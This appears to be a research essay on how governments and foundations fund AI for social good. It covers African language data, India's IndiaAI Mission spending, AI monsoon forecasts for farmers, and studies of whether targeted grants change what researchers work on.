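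Grants make most sense where no company can expect to earn its money back. For a hypothetical language with 500,000 speakers, recording and labelling enough speech to train a model might cost $300,000. If 5% of speakers paid $1 a year for a voice service, the company would earn $25,000 a year and need 12 years to recover the cost of the data alone. A grant could pay for the recordings once and make them free to every developer, including the American exporters. AI4D's original aims included 46 African languages with 700 million speakers. AI4D and the Gates Foundation have set aside £8 million for languages, which would be about £174,000 per language if split evenly across all 46.

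Languages such as Swahili and Hausa probably need less help, because they have tens of millions of speakers and companies already compete for them. A donor that spends its language budget on these languages reaches more users per pound but may pay for work that a company would have done.

Grants can also pay for people who can evaluate AI systems before governments buy them. J-PAL's *What we heard—and learned—at the India AI Impact Summit* reports that local languages, data and institutions affect whether a system is useful and fair. If an American group offers Kenya's health ministry a system that answers patients' questions, someone has to check whether it can interpret a teenager's questions in Sheng and whether it gives safe advice when the nearest clinic is a day's walk away. AI4D's researchers in Nairobi and Embu could do that work for a small fraction of the contract's price, and the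 ministry could use their findings to demand changes before it signs.

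## India's AI mission and its social applications

India funds its national AI programme from its own budget, so Indian ministers choose the aims and don't depend on a foreign donor. In March 2024 the cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) for the IndiaAI Mission over five years. That was $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time, or less than $1 per person.

### Planned and actual spending

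The mission has seven parts. The government gave the planned amounts in a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament:

| Part | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 44% |
| Innovation centre, for Indian AI models | 1,971 | 19% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| Datasets | 200 | 2% |
| Training, start-up finance, safety and overheads | 2,949 | 28% |

Only the applications part of the mission specifically funds tools in fields such as health and farming. Its budget would be about 138 crore rupees ($17 million) a year if spread evenly over time.

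Spending has been much lower than planned. The table below combines figures, in crore rupees, from Outlook Business's *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget* and the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by an Indian think tank.

| Financial year | First budget | Revised budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | Not in these figures |
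| 2026–27 | 1,000 | – | – |

If the mission spends its latest budgets in full, it will have used about 1,819 crore, or 18% of the total, in three of its five years. To use the rest, it would have to spend almost 4,300 crore a year in the last two, more than four times its current budget, so the headline figure is better read as an upper limit. Officials described the smaller 2026–27 budget as deliberate, according to Telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay*, while experts warned that India could fall behind without more public money.

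The government presented that budget in February 2026, the month it hosted the international AI Impact Summit. Summit announcements can also include previously announced money. The British AI fund listed there, for example, was probably money the UK had already announced for AI4D.

It is also hard to trace how much of the money has reached social uses. The independent website veda.ng notes that a ministerial reply to parliament that month gave the planned amount for each part of the mission and the cash received each year, but not how much was spent on each part.

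### Cheap computing time

The computing part of the mission offers Indian start-ups and researchers time on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most large AI models, at a subsidised 65 rupees an hour (less than $1). The cabinet promised at least 10,000 GPUs, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*. By October 2025, the government's press office, PIB, reported 38,000.

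Private companies supply the chips for India's AI mission. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that they may also sell computing time to foreign customers. If those customers pay more, an Indian health start-up could have to wait, unless the government's contracts reserve enough capacity for subsidised users.

By July 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The average project got about 39,000 hours, which would run 54 GPUs for a month and cost the team roughly $30,000.

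Most of the subsidy has gone to teams that build general-purpose models. The Takshashila Institution puts their share at over 85% of more than 1,100 crore rupees. That total exceeds the 819 crore the mission could have spent by March 2026 under its revised budget, so it probably includes support that the government has approved but not yet paid. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* instead describes the 85% as computing's share of everything the mission has spent.

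The 9.3 million hours of chip time probably exclude the hours used by model builders. All 38,000 chips running together could supply that much time in about ten days. Dividing the subsidy of 1,100 crore rupees by 9.3 million hours also gives about 1,180 rupees an hour, far more than such chips normally cost to rent.

The government has selected 20 proposals for Indian models. The recipients include Sarvam AI, which has built models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters; Gnani.AI, which works on speech; and BharatGen, a multilingual project led by the university IIT Bombay. The government planned to take a 1–2% stake in Sarvam in return for computing time, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15–30 million. Unlike a grant, it would give taxpayers a share of any profit.

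Ministers hope that these models will let people use public services in their own languages. A farmer who can't read could ask aloud about crop insurance. The agriculture ministry already has a voice chatbot for such questions, according to IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods*. But a bank could use the same speech model to sell loans, so the subsidy serves a social aim only if someone builds a social service with it.

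### From use cases to working tools

The applications part of India's AI mission supports tools for specific public problems, partly through an innovation challenge. It has identified 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data & AI Labs* (2026). The fields include healthcare, agriculture, governance and climate, but also cybersecurity and financial regulation.

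By August 2026 the mission had produced 62 prototypes and 20 tools in use, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If all of them came from the list of 762 ideas, about 8% of the ideas reached a prototype and fewer than 3% reached users. That is not necessarily a poor result, since listing an idea takes little effort. A better test would be whether a ministry keeps paying for a tool after the mission's support ends, and whether the tool improves the service.

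### Who made the monsoon forecasts

The mission seems to have contributed little to India's largest well-documented social use of AI. In 2025 the agriculture ministry texted AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38.8 million farmers in 13 states.

A team led from the University of Chicago, with researchers from IIT Bombay, IISc Bangalore and Berkeley, chose and combined the weather models. The two AI models were Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's European model, AIFS. Both are open, and AI models like these can run on desktop computers, so the project had little need for subsidised GPUs. AIM for Scale, an initiative backed by the Gates Foundation and the United Arab Emirates, provided part of the funding. *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*, from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, does not list the IndiaAI Mission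 among the partners.

Farmers without irrigation need to know when steady rain will begin. If they sow after a few wet days and a long dry spell follows, the seedlings can die. Before 2025, public forecasts made several weeks ahead covered only the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, in the far south. That date is a poor guide to when the rains start elsewhere.

### How the forecast worked

*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) defines the local start of the monsoon as the first five-day wet spell that brings at least the usual rain for such a spell and is not followed by a ten-day dry spell within 30 days.

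They reasoned that a forecast is useful only if it improves on what farmers already know. A farmer knows the usual date and can see whether the rain has started. The researchers represented this knowledge with a simple calculation:

chance of onset next week, if the rain has not started = usual chance of onset in that week ÷ usual chance of onset after today

In one region, the historical chance that the monsoon starts in the week after 26 June is 9%, because it has usually started by then. The chance that it starts any time after 26 June is about 21%. For a farmer still waiting for the monsoon on that date, the chance that it starts in the coming week is therefore 9 ÷ 21, or about 42%.

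More than a week ahead, the AI models did not reliably improve on this calculation when used alone. The researchers therefore combined it with the two models' rainfall forecasts, weighting each source at each forecast range with a statistical method fitted to past seasons. A predicted wet spell counted for more at times of year when it was likely to be the real start of the monsoon.

The messages gave probabilities instead of advice. If there is a 30% chance that the first rain is a false start, a family that depends on one crop may wait, while a family that earns a wage in town may sow. The ministry can't know which choice suits each household. Focus groups with farmers helped shape the wording.

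### How accurate it was

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Over the seasons from 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast scored about 15% better one week ahead than the simple calculation and 25% better than historical dates alone. The advantage shrank at longer ranges but lasted for four weeks.

These results may slightly overstate the system's accuracy, because the AI models had trained on weather from many of the same years. The 2025 season was a better test, since the researchers archived each forecast before they knew the outcome. The monsoon reached the mainland on 24 May, eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. The system predicted the pause and scored about 20% better overall than historical dates. This advantage was larger than in a normal year because the historical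 dates did unusually badly, while the forecast was about as accurate as usual.

*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) found that no model was best across all regions and measures, and that there were too few seasons to rank the models with confidence. The team's own benchmark therefore does not support the institute's announcement, which says that the two AI models "consistently outperformed" the others. The team chose the two partly for practical reasons.

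The forecasts were also coarse. Each covered a square about 200 km across and gave the chance of monsoon onset for each week. A farmer could use them to choose a crop or arrange a loan, but not to pick the day to sow.

### What the farmers did

After sending the forecasts, the government surveyed farmers by telephone in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, two of the 13 states. According to IANS, 31–52% said they had changed their planting decisions, mostly about sowing times and land preparation. The survey didn't include similar farmers who got no forecast, so it can't show how many would have changed their plans anyway.

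Asking farmers about their decisions is still reasonable. Aitken and colleagues argue that a single year's harvest is a misleading measure, because a farmer who expects a dry spell might buy seed that survives drought but yields less. If it rains, the harvest will be smaller even though the choice was sensible. Earlier randomised trials also found that farmers change their plans in response to forecasts.

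PxD's *Monsoon onset forecast dissemination to farmers in India Kharif 2025* describes a further study by the non-profit, which designed the messages. The study compares areas in the state of Odisha that received both voice calls and texts with areas that received only texts. This comparison can show whether adding calls helps farmers understand and use a forecast, but not the effect of the forecast itself.

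Sending the messages cost less than half a cent per farmer, according to the Innovation Commission (2025), or under $200,000 in total. The economist Michael Kremer, who helps lead the Chicago project, estimates that farmers gain more than $100 for every dollar the government invests. If the only cost counted is sending the messages, an average gain of 50 cents per farmer would produce that return, for example $50 for one farmer in a hundred. The estimate is therefore plausible, but it would be much lower if it included the cost of the rain gauges, weather models and research.

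### The 2026 season

In May 2026 the India Meteorological Department (IMD), the national weather service, launched its own AI monsoon forecast. It covers 3,196 blocks (subdivisions of districts) up to four weeks ahead. Rediff's *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (2026) puts the error at around four days. The agriculture ministry distributes the forecasts through its digital services. A public agency has now taken over work that outside researchers and donors began, a step that many of the pilots in other countries have not reached.

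The state of Telangana sends the new forecasts by WhatsApp as text, pictures and voice notes, with help from the charity Evidence Action. According to Evidence Action's *AI Access Initiative supports Telangana's AI weather advisory for farmers*, a research partner will evaluate the service. Voice notes help people who can't read, but WhatsApp requires a more capable phone than text messages do. An earlier effort in the state saved some farmers up to $560 each, according to World Bank findings reported by EPIC India. Since $560 is the maximum, the typical saving was probably smaller.

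The IMD predicted on 15 May that the monsoon would reach Kerala five days early, but *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes a delayed monsoon, erratic rain in June and weak local advice for small farmers. The Kerala forecast is separate from the block forecasts, so its failure doesn't show that they failed too. The IMD could settle the question by publishing each block's weekly probabilities beside the date when steady rain began. Bad forecasts can do harm. The crop scientist Arun Shanker warns in SciDev.Net's *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that a false early start can kill seedlings and force farmers to pay for a second sowing.

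### Computing or data

Indian critics fault the mission mainly for spending slowly and for favouring computing over data. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that global competition will make computing cheaper whether or not India subsidises it, and that chips lose most of their value within years. Sahdev sees India's advantage in its many languages, which the mission could record and share.

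The planned budget partly supports this argument, since it allocates 44% to computing and 2% to datasets. According to PIB, the mission's data platform, AIKosh, held 7,541 datasets and 273 models in February 2026. It had recorded 26,000 downloads by December 2025, only about three per item. More money for data would therefore help only if it paid for data that people want to use.

Sahdev's argument against spending on computing is weaker. A team that needs chips this year gains nothing from lower prices in 2030, and the private suppliers bear much of the loss as their chips age.

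The monsoon project needed historical rainfall records and a list of farmers' phone numbers far more than it needed GPUs. But Aitken and colleagues found that the combined forecast lost little accuracy when they used a shorter rainfall record. The long record was more useful for testing, because it let the researchers check the AI models on seasons from 1965 to 1978, before the models' training data began. Countries with shorter records could still make such forecasts, but they would have fewer past seasons to check for errors before sending forecasts to farmers.

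## Whether public money changes what AI-for-good researchers work on

Governments fund AI for health, climate and development partly to change what researchers study. Suppose that 10 of a country's 40 AI groups work on flood warnings. The government invites proposals on floods, and five years later half of all AI groups say they work on the subject. This could have happened in four ways:

| Explanation | What changed | Evidence that would show it |
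|---|---|---|
| People changed topic | 10 other groups switched to floods | The same scientists' papers, data and partners change after the call |
| People relabelled their work | 10 other groups began to describe what they already did as flood research | New words in the abstracts, but the same methods and data |
| New people entered | 20 new flood groups started | Authors with no earlier papers in the field |
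| Unfunded groups closed | 20 groups on other topics shut down | Payrolls and publications that stop |

Relabelling and closures would raise the share without adding any flood research. To find out what happened, someone would have to follow individual scientists for several years before and after the call, and compare the winners, who are the only people on a list of awards, with rejected applicants and people who never applied.

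### Moving a scientist to a new topic

The best-known estimate of what it costs to change a scientist's topic comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded when NIH, the US medical research agency, set money aside for one-time competitions on topics it chose. In its ordinary competitions, scientists propose their own topics.

Myers measured how close each competition was to a scientist's earlier work with an algorithm that finds related medical articles. In simplified form:

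similarity = sum, over all terms, of (weight in document A × weight in document B)

weight = how much the document uses the term × √(1 ÷ how common the term is)

Rare terms therefore count for more. If two documents share a term that occurs in one article in 10,000, it adds 100 times as much to their score as an equally prominent term that occurs in one article in 100.

Scientists mostly applied when the topic was very close to their existing work. Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Money had much less influence. NIH would have to offer about four times as much expected funding to make a scientist's next project one standard deviation less similar to earlier work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), which reproduces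 the abstract of an earlier version, puts the extra funding at $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small change in research topic. For a scientist who has tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between moving on to a dengue vaccine and moving on to a vaccine for the monkey version of HIV. Expected funding is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a $300,000 grant with a one-in-five chance is worth $60,000. NIH could quadruple that by offering $1.2 million at the same odds, or by funding four applicants in five at $300,000 each.

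The estimate may not apply to AI. A single piece of medical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while an AI team can switch from analyzing street photographs to analyzing X-rays with the same computers. The team would still need patient data and a doctor willing to work with it. There seems to be no similar estimate for AI researchers.

NIH also didn't choose its topics at random. Staff told Myers they often used these competitions to fill gaps where NIH had no active grants. If scientists had good reasons to avoid those subjects, the estimate may exaggerate the cost of moving them to an ordinary subject. Pressure from Congress may make the estimate too low, because the diseases Congress names tend to be ones where research looks promising. But NIH dilutes that pressure. When Congress asked for research on Zika after the 2016 outbreak, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broad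 competition that covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

Targeted funding may be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. Myers found that more productive scientists pursue these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. But high switching costs suggest funding researchers who already work on the topic. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of biomedical publications, cites earlier research that concluded this is the best way to promote a topic. A government that wants better flood warnings, for example, would probably get more from hydrologists who already use some AI than from an AI team that has worked on online advertising.

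### What happens after the grant

Madsen and Nielsen (2024), in *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, followed 10,475 British grant recipients in physics, engineering and bioscience. They paired scientists on thematic grants, whose aims were set by the funder, with similar scientists who had proposed their own aims, and compared the topics of their papers before, during and after the grant. Scientists with thematic grants changed their interests more, but both groups tended to drift back after the grant ended. An earlier version of Myers's study found the same for many NIH recipients, according to ACSH, a US advocacy group.

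Even the temporary shift may not be entirely due to the money. Mancuso and Broström, in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, studied targeted calls from a Swedish foundation, comparing winners, rejected applicants and similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved closer to the topic of the call than non-applicants did, but winners and rejected applicants did not differ significantly.

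This result has two plausible explanations. Writing a proposal may give scientists ideas and partners that they keep even if they don't get the grant, so a call may influence many more scientists than it funds. Alternatively, the applicants may already have been moving towards the topic, and the call may have changed little. A funder could test this by offering help with applications to a random half of eligible scientists. If that half later did more work on the topic than the other half, the call would have changed their direction.

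Project descriptions also seem to change more easily than the research itself. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared EU and NIH health programmes and found that funding policy clearly reshaped the projects they funded but had a more moderate effect on the resulting publications. This gap could arise because researchers relabelled existing work, or because they proposed ambitious projects and then fell back on familiar methods.

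There is less evidence on new entrants and closures. *Science, Interrupted* examines NIH-funded laboratories whose grant renewals were delayed. Over the two years around the delay, they cut spending by more than 20% in an average month and by more than 90% at the lowest point, mostly by paying less to staff. Laboratories with other grants coped better. Although a delay is not a closure, a small group that depends on one funder could easily lose its staff this way. Members of the US weather institute AI2ES feared such losses when NSF refused to renew its grant.

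Grants can also influence people who never receive them. Myers and Lanahan (2022) studied US Department of Energy research grants of $150,000 to $1 million for small firms, most of them for inventions that the department had specified. According to NBER slides on the study, tracing the benefits to other inventors through citations alone would miss about half of them. A funder that counts only its recipients' papers and the work that cites them may therefore underestimate what its AI grants achieve. The study measures innovation, though, not whether scientists changed topic.

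### What surveys of AI for good have counted

Most surveys of AI for good count projects or papers without tracking the researchers behind them. They can show where the work is concentrated, but not whether public money led researchers to work in those areas.

Health was already prominent in 2018. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) reviewed 43 contributions to early events in the field and linked eight of them to health, more than to any other of the UN's 17 Sustainable Development Goals. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) found that papers on using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) for social good cluster on health and on the goal for peace, justice and strong institutions. Papers on health and the environment more often specify where the work applies, while papers on institutions tend to treat their subject as the same everywhere.

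The consultancy McKinsey's *How Asia is harnessing AI for social good* reports more than 600 uses of AI for the UN Sustainable Development Goals, up from 170 in 2018, though many were stuck at the pilot stage. Some of the increase may come from a wider search. McKinsey also linked 40% of more than 20,000 private investments in AI to the goals, but the goals include economic growth and industry, so much ordinary business software could qualify.

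Research on AI and sustainability is concentrated in a few countries. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) counted how often countries appear in this research, either as subjects or as places where the authors work. The United States appeared 2,548 times and China 2,286, compared with 438 for Italy and 386 for Brazil. Several of the least represented countries also face some of the most severe environmental changes. Foundations do little to correct this. McKinsey's *AI for social good* looked at AI grants for the UN Sustainable Development Goals from a group of mostly American foundations, and found that only 10% went to organisations based in low- or middle-income countries between 2018 and 2023. The share that benefits those countries could be higher, because a charity based in London may work in Malawi.

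The most detailed count of publicly funded work is Nananukul and Kejriwal's *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* (2026). They used a language model to classify 58,746 NIH projects from 2025 by title and abstract, and found that 9,363 (15.9%) develop or apply AI. Cancer, ageing and mental health received half the AI money. Only 14.7% of the AI projects involved putting a tool into use, and 5.7% concerned health disparities between social groups.

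AI projects received 13.4% more money on average than other projects. That gives scientists a reason to mention AI in their proposals, but it doesn't show that doing so raises the award, since AI projects may need more data and staff.

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) suggests a way to detect such relabelling. It separately tracks papers that use AI methods and papers that mention any of 60 AI-related terms. If a government launched an AI programme and mentions then rose much faster than use, relabelling would be a likely cause. In the physical sciences and engineering, papers that mention AI already outnumber papers that use it, though this may be because many of them develop AI methods instead of applying them to a research question.

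### Industry and AI-written proposals

Public funders also compete for researchers' attention with companies, which spend far more on AI. A company can attract a university team with a grant, free computing time or the prospect of a job, without asking the team to give up a social aim.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Tobacco companies paid for research that attributed smoking's harms to other causes, and scientists who needed grants had a reason to choose questions that did not threaten the companies. This history shows how corporate money can influence a field, but not how many AI researchers have changed their questions because of it.

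Using AI to write proposals may also be narrowing research. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) reports on a study of 5,700 confidential grant proposals and 131,000 awards from NSF and NIH between 2021 and 2025. The study linked the use of language models to less original ideas that often resembled earlier projects. The confidential proposals came from only two large universities, according to *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes the same data. If proposals on AI for health become more alike, the cause may therefore be applicants' use of language models rather than the wording of funding calls.

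### Changed words in American grants

In early 2025 US federal agencies began to screen grants for words linked to diversity, gender and climate, which gave researchers an unusual chance to study relabelling. The studies that followed are not about AI for good, but the same agencies fund much of that work.

Grist, an environmental news site, found that the number of NSF grants with "climate change" in the title or abstract fell from 889 in 2023 to 148 in 2025, while "extreme weather" became more common. Part of the fall happened because NSF made fewer awards overall. The AAU, an association of research universities, cites a count of about 8,650 awards in 2025, down from an average of 11,380 over the previous four years. Based on those figures, the share of grants that mention climate change fell from about 7.8% to 1.7%. If the share had stayed the same, about 675 grants would have mentioned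 it in 2025.

Trent Ford, the Illinois state climatologist, told Grist that he now writes "weather extremes" in proposals, and that grants obviously about climate change get through if they don't use that phrase. Conversely, a scientist at the Agriculture Department said that a project on growing plants without soil had little to do with climate and carried a climate label only to satisfy the Biden administration. The Trump administration then cancelled it because of the label. Comparing climate funding under the two presidents by counting words will therefore exaggerate the change in research.

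At NIH, words associated with diversity fell by 51% in new grant abstracts between October and November 2024, according to the BMJ Group. The researchers analysed 17,701 grants, using a word list compiled by news organisations. Trump won the election in November but had not yet taken office, so official screening cannot explain the initial fall. The decrease from January 2024 to June 2025 was 25%. The researchers compared two versions of 1,967 grants and found that the listed words disappeared from the 2025 versions at ten times the rate of other words.

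Xie, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Still funded, no longer counted*, come closest to separating a change in wording from a change in research. In March 2025 NIH told its staff to have "DEI language removed" from grants that did not support diversity, equity and inclusion activities. NIH's software uses the same text to calculate spending on each subject. The researchers followed 37,790 continuing awards. Among those that NIH had counted as minority health research, 99.4% kept that category if their summaries stayed the same, but only 15.7% did if the summaries no longer named a racial or ethnic group, although the projects kept their funding.

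Reviewers then compared the old and new summaries of 70 projects that had dropped the name of a group. In 20 cases, only the wording had changed. In 49, the new summary also changed the description of an aim, outcome or other part of the study that concerned the group. A rewritten summary doesn't prove that the research changed, so Xie and colleagues looked at clinical trial records. Among trials that had named the group in their eligibility rules, 7 of 45 later dropped it when the grant summary had dropped it, compared with 5 of 105 when the summary was unchanged. The difference suggests that some of the research changed, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance.

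NIH's published total for minority health fell from $2.6 billion in 2024 to $1.9 billion in 2025. Relabelling explains only part of this drop. In the researchers' narrower set of grants, continuing projects that had lost both the name and the category accounted for about a fifth of the net fall, and most of the rest came from projects that did not appear in the 2025 data.

The edits may also mean that more than 5.7% of NIH's AI projects address health disparities, because Nananukul and Kejriwal based their count on abstracts from 2025, the year NIH had these words removed.

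Economists appear to have changed topics as well as words. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) collected 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 and compared US universities that depend heavily on federal research money with those that depend on it less. After the government's list of flagged words became public, the share of papers that used them in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points more at the dependent universities. Papers mainly about one of these subjects accounted for about half of the decline. The decline also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, which suggests that economists were censoring themselves.

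The effect was about half as large and no longer statistically significant when Rohner and colleagues followed individual economists and classified them only by their own university. The study could also easily have missed a change in climate research, because before 2025 only a quarter of papers on the environment used a flagged word in that context.

The result still contrasts with Myers's finding that it takes a great deal of money to get scientists to change their research topic even slightly. This may be partly because economists rarely need new equipment, but avoiding a subject is also easier than learning one. An economist can drop a paper on race and continue with another already under way, while a vaccine researcher who moves to a new disease may need years to become good at studying it. It may therefore be cheaper for a government to drive researchers away from AI for climate than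 to attract them back.

### When foundations and companies pay

Companies and philanthropies fund AI for good alongside governments. In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, the French government and its partners launched Current AI, a foundation that funds public-interest AI. Fortune (2025) reported that it would start with $400 million from France, other countries, philanthropies and technology companies, including Google and Salesforce. The foundation aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years, most of which had still to be raised at launch.

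Others give on a smaller scale. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *As the World Races to Accelerate AI* announced $75.8 million for 149 grants in 13 countries, or about $509,000 each. The People-First AI Fund's first $50 million included $40.5 million for 208 American community groups, an average of $195,000, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Humanity AI, a fund for AI that serves people as well as profit, has made more than $18 million in grants, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*.

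| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Over $700 million a year | AI research of all kinds |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion planned over five years | Computing, models, applications and data |
| Current AI | $400 million to start | Public-interest AI |
| McGovern Foundation | $75.8 million announced | AI for human welfare, and institutions that govern AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | $50 million, and another $50 million in 2026 | Non-profits and community groups |
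| AI4D | £63.6 million over five years | AI research and tools in Africa and Asia |

Spread over five years, Current AI's first $400 million would come to $80 million a year, about a ninth of NSF's AI budget. If Current AI reached its target, it would spend $500 million a year. Because NSF's figure includes research with no social aim, Current AI could at that size become one of the world's largest supporters of public-interest AI.

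Foundations can also give up control over how their grants are used, which government agencies seldom do. The OpenAI Foundation's first grants were unrestricted, so each community group could decide how to use the money. This gave the foundation little influence over individual projects, but it still chose the groups, and a group that hopes for a second grant may hesitate to criticise OpenAI.

A government agency can steer research by changing how much AI money each of its divisions gets, even without a new call for proposals. In its budget request for 2026, NSF proposed raising AI spending in biology from the $20 million planned for 2024 to $50 million, and cutting it in computer science from $342 million to $285 million. That would favour biologists who use AI over computer scientists who develop it.

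When governments, companies and foundations finance a fund together, its founders usually agree on broad themes before anyone applies. Current AI, one such fund, began with three areas, according to the MacArthur Foundation, a partner in it. One is data, including locally relevant datasets for healthcare and the media. This choice suits researchers who need such data and could also suit a company that wants to train models on it.

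The headline total doesn't show how much each backer gave or how many votes it has. If a government pays a quarter of the money but has one vote among ten partners, it helps fund priorities that its own parliament cannot change. If it can veto grants, it has influence over the other partners' money. In other joint programmes, such as AI4D, the funders keep control of the main choices. A joint fund could address most of these concerns by publishing each backer's contribution, votes and any conditions.

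### The objection that the money starts from the tool

A funding call for "AI for health" excludes every remedy that doesn't use AI. In an invented example, a health ministry wants more people with diabetic eye disease to get treatment. A hospital could spend 100,000 on software that finds 50 more patients, or 2,000 per patient. It could also spend 40,000 on a clerk to phone people who missed their appointments, which would bring in 60 more patients at about 670 each, but an AI fund couldn't pay for the clerk.

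Such funding can also change the organisations that receive it. *Funding AI for Good* (2025), a paper on how funders see AI's role, cites earlier research that found grants often push charities and similar groups towards data-driven tools, even when this detracts from their original missions. A charity that runs a good telephone helpline might build a chatbot because it can get a grant for one.

The usual reply is that research agencies exist to find out what new methods can do, and hospitals already have money for staff such as clerks. This reply works well for NIH as a whole, because 84% of its projects in 2025 did not involve AI. AI is also sometimes the cheaper remedy. India's monsoon forecasts, for example, cost far less per farmer than a visiting adviser would.

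But the reply assumes that the other budgets stay intact. If the ministry pays the 100,000 for software out of its clinics' budget, and clerks could keep bringing in patients at the same cost, it gains 50 patients and loses 150. This is a risk with mobilised money, such as the funds for the EU's Apply AI strategy. A similar problem arises when AI funding is maintained or grows while related budgets shrink, as in British research and aid.

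Funders can also favor AI in budgets meant to be open to any remedy. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) searched 40,514 US federal funding notices from 2009 to 2024 and identified 407 awards that fund AI and encourage recipients to use it to meet the grant's goals. Agencies sought AI for fields including law enforcement, education and healthcare, but mostly set no conditions on how recipients could use it. These awards are a small part of federal grantmaking, so AI had not displaced other remedies on a large scale by 2024.

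Whether an AI-only call makes sense depends on what the funder wants to learn or achieve. A science agency has to fund software to find out whether it can detect eye disease. But if a health ministry wants fewer people to go blind, it should name that result in its call, consider proposals for a clerk alongside those for software, and ask every applicant for the cost per patient treated.
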